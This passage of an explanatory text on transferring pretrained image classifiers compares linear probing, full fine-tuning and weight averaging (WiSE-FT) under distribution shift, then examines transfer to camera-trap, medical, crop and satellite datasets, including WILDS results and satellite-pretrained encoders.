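In the example, the second step starts at v = 3.75, where the error is already zero, so no weight moves. In the real networks, this method averaged 85.7% on familiar pictures and 68.9% on shifted ones, slightly better on both than either method alone. On Living-17 it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) proposes that the change is also small because probing makes the final layer's weights larger. Its experiments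 were on language models.

A good final layer does not always prevent the loss. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's own zero-shot layer, built from the class names, and the model still lost 12 points on ImageNet-A. That layer classified only 76.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so fine-tuning still had many errors to correct, and correcting them changed the features. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that the method was generally ineffective for vision transformers with little labelled target data, and that fine-tuning the whole model often made performance notably worse.

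### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning change the features and then undo part of the change. Their method, WiSE-FT, keeps a copy of the original model's weights, θ₀, fine-tunes the model in the usual way to get θ₁, and takes a weighted average of every pair of corresponding weights:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 makes it 0.25. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running either of the two models.

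Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starts usually produces a network that performs no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the original, and every mixture of their weights stays accurate. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer, the original model was more confident on shifted pictures and the trained one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the mixture's predictions tended to match those of whichever model was more accurate on that kind of picture.

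The table shows their results for the large model with α = 0.5, and results from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) for a base-size CLIP. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Large, final layer only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
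| Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Large, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| Base-size CLIP, zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | – | 50.1 |
| Base-size, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 45.1 | – | 36.6 |
| Base-size, averaged | 82.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 51.6 | – | 47.6 |

The large averaged model beats both of the models it combines on every test. Averaging helps the base-size model less, leaving it 2.5 points below the original on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Averaging also does not preserve all the effective robustness. By the line used above, the large averaged model has about 2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, down from almost 6.

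The method also protects against a bad choice of settings. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes at two learning rates, the results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 on shifted pictures. A user who looks only at ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the worse setting. On six further shifts, α = 0.5 raised the fine-tuned model's score by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it lowered the score on pictures like the training ones by at most 0.3.

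Averaging needs an original model that can already classify images, but an encoder without a text network cannot do this on its own. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore trains a linear probe first, fine-tunes from it, and averages the linear-probe and fine-tuned models.

### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

Training does not change how a network uses a direction that is absent from the new pictures, whether that use is helpful or harmful. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by planting a shortcut, a small yellow square added to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and transferred it to several other tasks whose training pictures had no squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted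 how many it now got wrong.

The networks pretrained with the square were more sensitive to it than networks pretrained on clean pictures. This held across the target tasks, even when only a small share of the pretraining pictures contained the square. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The group then put squares on the target training pictures at random, so the square no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning now removed the shortcut, but training only the final layer did not fully remove it. Freezing the earlier layers preserves bad features along with good ones, which is a disadvantage of the linear probe.

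ImageNet has cues of its own that nobody planted. A round yellow shape makes networks trained on ImageNet more likely to answer "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern makes them more likely to answer "chainlink fence". Salman and colleagues pasted these cues onto test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. The cues influenced the answers of networks pretrained on ImageNet, whether frozen or fully fine-tuned, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

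Fine-tuning is even less likely to remove a cue that the new data also contain. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray model in which one component responded to text printed in the corners of the images. The component responded to the text on 123 of the test X-rays before fine-tuning and on 121 of the same X-rays after full fine-tuning. The training X-rays had the same kind of text, which was correlated with how common disease was at each institution, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from using it.

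### Does the trade-off persist?

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of base-size CLIP models on ImageNet-A by 13.5 points in results from 2026. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original representation survives fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a list of numbers down into a few active features from a large dictionary, and trained it on the original model. 19% of the original features survived ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 43% for weight averaging.

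These percentages probably overstate the loss, since a dictionary made for one model can fail on another that encodes the same information differently. But a second measure, which is unaffected by rotating or rescaling the features, also fell from 1.00 to 0.40, and only to 0.83 with averaging. Penalising the distance between a picture's old and new features kept this measure at 1.00 and, according to Morelli and colleagues, recovered most of the robustness. Their method adds a penalty for activating features that the original model did not use on that picture. They report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted tests.

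Pretraining on more data does not necessarily make a model more robust after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight shifted ImageNet sets at a time and tested them on the other seven. A CLIP model pretrained on two billion web pictures was the most robust before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did worse than models pretrained on far less. The same happened to models pretrained on 400 million pictures, but not to those pretrained on 100 million. For the two-billion-picture models, a linear probe worked best.

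Models trained only on labelled pictures did not collapse in this way. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet gained 1.3 points on the other sets with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6 with weight averaging. Three of the eight sets are altered versions of the same validation photographs, so training on one helps somewhat with the other two. This may explain part of the gains, but it can't explain the CLIP models' losses.

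*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found full fine-tuning the most robust of seven methods and linear probing the least. Each model trained on one of six styles of image, such as photographs, infographics or quick drawings, and was tested on the others. Full fine-tuning scored 73% on average in these tests and linear probing 61%. This seems to contradict the 2022 result on DomainNet, where linear probing led by 24 points. Weaker pretrained features could explain the difference, since fine-tuning also did better in 2022 when the features were worse.

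The evidence on newer encoders is more scattered. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv3 to find manipulated regions in images. With only 5,123 training images, the small and base-size versions became unstable and averaged 0.221 and 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The suggested remedy is low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Further training can also improve an encoder's performance under distribution shift. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), training SigLIP 2 further without class labels raised its score on camera-trap pictures taken at new locations from 11.3 to 16.9, and using the pictures' metadata raised it to 21.4.

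### Freezing, fine-tuning or averaging

A linear probe is safer than fine-tuning when the encoder already separates the classes well, labelled pictures are scarce and later pictures are likely to look different. The last layer isn't always the best to probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the middle layers of a vision transformer became more useful as pictures differed more from its pretraining data.

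Full fine-tuning makes more sense when the encoder lacks features that the task needs, or when future pictures will closely resemble the labelled ones. For example, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) reports low scores for linear probes on satellite images of infrastructure, while a fine-tuned DINOv3 reached 0.579 and a supervised ResNet-18 reached 0.392. Full fine-tuning is also the better way to remove a known shortcut, provided the user can supply pictures in which that shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

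Averaging is almost always worth trying once someone has decided to fine-tune a CLIP-type model, because it needs no further training. It helped even on satellite and camera-trap pictures, where the original model was less than 30% accurate. The botanical garden could fine-tune CLIP on its 2,040 photographs, average the result with the original, and compare both with a linear probe. The comparison should use a few hundred labelled photographs from another season or camera, since held-out pictures from the original collection could easily favour the wrong model.

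## Satellites, camera traps, crops and cells: transfer to working datasets

The results of Kornblith and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the network with the best ImageNet score, but their 12 datasets came almost entirely from the web, as ImageNet did. Many people need to classify images that are rarely posted online, such as microscope images of cells or photos from camera traps. In 2023, Fang and colleagues tested the same advice on such images and found that a better ImageNet score brought little or no improvement on most of their datasets.

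### Six datasets from outside the web

Experts had assembled all six datasets for practical purposes. Four came from Kaggle, a site where organisations publish data and people compete for the best score. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks on each dataset, with ImageNet accuracies ranging from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet-B4). They tried many training settings and kept each network's best result, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the low scores.

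| Dataset | Task | Training images | Measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal | 14,071 | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severity of diabetic eye disease, from 0 to 4 | 2,930 | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images of cells, 28 labels | 22,582 | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
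| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin cancer or not | 46,372 | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Four diseases or a healthy leaf | 17,118 | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Ten kinds of land use, from satellite images | 21,600 | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades beyond chance, and weights a two-grade mistake four times as heavily as a one-grade mistake. F1 combines the share of a class's pictures that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

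The last two columns cover only the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet. Ten more ImageNet points went with 2.9 more points on the protein images, but only 0.2 more on cassava leaves. The correlation is highest on melanoma, but the slope there is close to zero.

The next table gives scores for some of the networks, with every measure multiplied up to a scale of 100.

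| Network | ImageNet | Camera traps | Eye disease | Proteins | Melanoma | Cassava | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 63.6 | 88.4 | 38.5 | 92.8 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 92.9 | 67.9 | 95.3 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 67.2 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 82.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 69.9 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 92.1 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 98.7 |
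| CLIP, large, 336-pixel images | 85.4 | 83.2 | 93.4 | 71.3 | 97.4 | 89.2 | 99.5 |

Moving from AlexNet to VGG-16 improved results on all six datasets. But EfficientNet-B4, which scores ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet, did slightly worse than VGG-16 on four of them.

Even the two steepest slopes depend on a few networks. Without ConvNeXt-tiny, the slope for the published camera-trap scores is about −0.03 instead of 0.11. On the protein images, the three vision transformers scored 58 to 61 and the 11 CNNs scored 67 to 70. The slope for the CNNs alone is about 0.12.

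### A plateau or a ceiling

A flat line can mean that scores have reached a plateau, where better ImageNet networks don't help although higher scores are possible, or a ceiling, where scores are already about as high as they can go. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is at its ceiling because even a mediocre network reaches 99%.

Accuracy on EuroSAT is close to the maximum. ResNet-50 misclassified only about 44 of the 5,400 test images, and chance alone typically moves a score this high by about 0.1 points. The slope of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence that better networks don't help. CLIP scored 0.3 points higher than ResNet-50, which means it made about a third fewer errors.

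Recognising a plateau requires finding a better result on the same test, achieved by other means. The eye-disease competition allowed this comparison because it had a hidden test set and a public ranking. The winners combined several models and scored 0.936. They also used more heavily altered training pictures, several image sizes and 88,702 extra photographs from an earlier competition.

Fang and colleagues then improved their own training in similar ways. They enlarged the images to 512 pixels, added the earlier competition's photographs and varied the colours and angles of the training pictures. Their new networks beat their original ones by at least 0.03 on the hidden test. ResNet-50 and the newer Inception-ResNet v2 both reached 0.896, and ResNet-152 reached 0.890, so the choice of network still made almost no difference. One of the winners' networks, also an Inception-ResNet v2, scored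 0.927 by itself, so higher scores were possible even though better ImageNet networks had not produced them.

Most of the gain seems to have come from altering the pictures. ResNet-50 scored 0.867 with simple crops and flips and 0.900 with the colour and angle changes. Fang and colleagues did not test the larger images or the extra photographs separately. The learning rate mattered about as much, since a value ten times too high lowered ResNet-50's score by roughly 0.035.

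Accuracy probably also plateaus on cassava leaves, though at a lower level. The competition's winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet-B4 and 89.4% for MobileNet, which is designed for phones, while a combination of models reached 91.3%.

### Changing the pretraining instead of the network

All 19 networks started from ImageNet weights, so the study measures how much a better ImageNet network helps. A flat slope does not mean that the garden or a hospital could do without pretraining.

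*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch on nine datasets, most of them photographs from the web. Pretraining raised accuracy from 29.1% to 86.3% on kinds of aircraft and from 83.2% to 90.4% on lymph-node tissue. The aircraft figure probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because the best network that Kornblith and colleagues trained from scratch did even better on aircraft than the pretrained ConvNeXt. Much of the 57-point gap must come from ConvNeXt's newer design or the way the group trained it.

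A high score after pretraining doesn't show that the pretraining was useful either. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of satellite encoders, therefore trains the same network from pretrained and from random weights and calculates

gain = (pretrained score − random-start score) / (pretrained score − chance)

Suppose two tasks each have ten equally common classes, so that guessing scores 10%. If a network scores 99% on the first task with pretraining and 97% without, the gain is 2 of the 89 points above chance, or about 2%. If it scores 80% and 50% on the second, the gain is 30 of 70 points, or about 43%. The second task is a much better test of the pretrained features, even though its score is lower.

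Fang and colleagues also tried CLIP's weights. CLIP pretraining gave better results than ImageNet on camera traps, proteins and cassava for both a ResNet-50 and a base-size vision transformer. The transformer gained most on camera traps, rising from 72.1% to 77.8%. But the ResNet-50 got worse on the other three datasets, including melanoma, where its score fell from 95.2 to 93.5. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the CLIP networks had a linear probe before full fine-tuning.

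### Why the ImageNet ranking fails here

Fang and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the difference between their results and the earlier ones. Their datasets have few classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten, and the same training procedure still showed a strong link between accuracy on it and accuracy on ImageNet. Their training sets were similar in size to those in the earlier study. The number of weights in a network was not a good predictor of accuracy either.

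They suspect that the source of the pictures matters. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, the six datasets are 152 to 231 from ImageNet, and the 12 earlier ones are 40 to 183. This supports their suspicion only loosely, because the protein images are the furthest away but have the steepest slope, while the cassava pictures are ordinary photographs of leaves but have almost no slope. ImageNet has very few plant classes, so its labels may matter more here than how its pictures look.

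A network's results on other working datasets predicted its performance better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Across all 19 networks, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in eye-disease scores, while the average score on the other five datasets accounted for 71%. For camera traps the figures were 56% and 70%. Melanoma was an exception, with ImageNet accuracy the slightly better predictor. A user who cannot test many networks could therefore start with one that has done well on several working datasets, even if those datasets have little in common with the user's own.

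### New cameras, new years and new regions

Fang and colleagues tested the camera-trap networks only at locations that were also in the training pictures. An ecologist who moves a camera needs to know how well the network works at a new location, where Beery and colleagues had found far more errors. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a larger test of performance at new locations for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets. They chose only datasets on which performance falls, so the collection shows how large such losses can be but not how common they are.

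The camera-trap dataset has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries, sorted into 182 classes, including one for empty frames. After training on pictures from 243 of the cameras, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 had a macro F1 of 47.0 on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and 31.0 on pictures from 48 new cameras. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

Accuracy and macro F1 can differ a lot because some species are rare. Suppose a camera takes 95 pictures of deer and five of ocelots, and a network labels every picture "deer". Its accuracy is 95%. Its F1 is 97% for deer and zero for ocelots, so its macro F1 is 49%. About a third of the pictures in WILDS are empty, and a few species make up much of the rest, so a network can keep most of its accuracy while failing to recognise the species that ecologists most want to find.

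Neither measure fully isolates the effect of location. Macro F1 covers only the species that appear in the test set, and accuracy depends on the number of empty frames. At another 32 new cameras, which had fewer empty frames, accuracy was 62.7%.

In the satellite test, a model classifies each image as one of 62 uses of a building or piece of land, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from before 2013 and tested them on images of other places, taken either in the same years or from 2016 onwards.

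| Region | Images from the training years (%) | Images from 2016 onwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 |

Accuracy fell by less than seven points overall but by 37 points in Africa. The network did well on older African images, so the drop can't be explained only by African images being harder. When the group replaced half of the training images with later ones, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on the same test. The training set has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, which may have made the network less robust to changes there.

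Koh and colleagues compared training methods on these datasets, not starting weights, so the results don't show how much better pretraining would help. Three methods designed to handle such shifts gave little or no benefit. The best raised macro F1 at new cameras from 31.0 to 32.8, and none improved accuracy in the worst region on the satellite test. The tumour-slide network in the same collection was trained from scratch, so its drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital is not evidence about ImageNet features.

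New camera locations remain difficult for newer encoders such as SigLIP 2, even after further training. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP models on both WILDS tasks with a penalty that limits how far the model's behaviour changes, and reports better robustness on the satellite images. But it describes a satellite test that holds out 17 whole countries and uses more than 340,000 training images rather than the original 76,863, so its scores may not be comparable with those of Koh and colleagues.

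### Pretraining on satellite images

An encoder trained on satellite images should have an advantage on satellite tasks, and the developers of such encoders often report one. *Earth AI* (2025), from Google, reports that its satellite encoder did 14.93% better on average than a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For *Landsat-Bench* (2025), Corley, Sharma and Crasto rebuilt existing datasets with images from the Landsat satellites. Encoders pretrained on Landsat images beat ImageNet ones by 4% in accuracy on the rebuilt EuroSAT, and by 5.1% in average precision on another dataset. Accuracy on the original EuroSAT was already so high that a gain of that size was almost impossible, so changing the sensor can bring accuracy well below the maximum.

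*Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found less benefit, with ImageNet pretraining remaining competitive. The findings probably conflict partly because the encoders being compared differ in size, design and training method as well as in training images.

In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) reduced this problem by pairing each of five satellite encoders with a closely matched general one. They tested the pairs on scene classification with few labels. On most datasets and measures, satellite pretraining helped three of the encoders (SatDINO, Scale-MAE and RemoteCLIP) and hurt the other two. SatMAE did up to 8.8 points worse than its partner with a linear probe, and the satellite version of DINOv3 did up to 22.5 points worse.

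SatMAE and Scale-MAE are the most useful comparison because both learned by filling in hidden parts of images from the same satellite collection, yet one did worse than its general-purpose counterpart and the other did better. The source of the pretraining images is therefore not enough to predict which encoder will do better. DINOv3's large deficit was measured with a linear probe, so full fine-tuning might recover part of it.

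Satellite pretraining does not seem to protect against bad labels either. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) fine-tuned encoders to label every pixel of an image, using training labels with deliberate mistakes. Encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more robust to the mistakes than those pretrained on web images. By one of the study's criteria, though, the two kinds were shown to be equivalent on only four of nine datasets, so a modest difference remains possible on the other five.

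In this field too, some tasks are so easy that models are hard to tell apart. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) compares 100 models, 45 of them pretrained on satellite or aerial data and 53 on ordinary images. It leaves out two well-known tasks because most models scored above 95% on them.

### Satellite scenes without labelled examples

Users without labels depend on zero-shot classification. The largest Perception Encoder, from Bolya and colleagues, scored 75.8% on RESISC, a dataset of 45 kinds of scene photographed from above, but 96.9% on both food and pets, 94.7% on cars and 91.4% on flowers.

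The overhead view accounts for only part of that gap. The same model scored only 78.5% on everyday scenes photographed from the ground, so scenes may be harder to classify than objects. But the everyday set has 397 classes and the satellite set only 45, so 75.8% on the satellite set is a weaker result than the similar scores suggest.

Enlarging the image network from 0.3 billion to 1.9 billion weights raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on satellite scenes, compared with 10.4 points on kinds of aircraft. EVA, with 17.5 billion weights, reached 76.9% on satellite scenes. Training on captioned videos helped more, raising the largest Perception Encoder from 71.8% to 75.8%. Those videos presumably show few satellite views, so some of the remaining errors may come from matching a scene to the wrong words rather than from failing to detect what is in it.

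### Bands, viewpoint, labels and rare classes

These tasks differ from ordinary photographs in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Many satellites record more than red, green and blue. EuroSAT's images have 13 bands, including infrared, but Fang and colleagues used only the three visible ones. Their networks still classified about 99% of images correctly, so the missing bands can't matter much for those ten broad classes. They could matter more for a task such as telling healthy crops from stressed ones, because healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light, which an ordinary pretrained network has no input for. Visible-light comparisons also can't show the advantage of encoders built for all the bands, and *geo-eval-harness* has to leave two such encoders out of its visible-light results.

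An unfamiliar viewpoint seems to be mainly a problem when labels are scarce. A zero-shot model has to recognise a stadium from above using only what it learned from the overhead pictures in its web training data. Even AlexNet reached 97.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on EuroSAT's 21,600 labelled images. A few hundred labelled images may therefore be more useful than a larger general model.

Fine distinctions are difficult even from a familiar viewpoint. Perception Encoder's zero-shot accuracy on iNaturalist 2017, which has thousands of species, was only 41.1%. The cassava diseases pose a similar problem, because a network can recognise leaves without having learned which marks distinguish one disease from another. The obvious remedy is to use labels at the right level of detail, as it was for makes and models of car.

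Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare classes. Only 8.8% of the melanoma images show a malignant lesion, so a program that calls every lesion harmless would be 91.2% accurate. Giving rare classes more weight in training is a common remedy, but when Koh and colleagues gave every class equal weight on the WILDS camera traps, macro F1 at new locations fell from 31.0 to 26.2. Additional pictures of the rare species, from as many different cameras as possible, would probably help more than giving extra weight to the few that exist.
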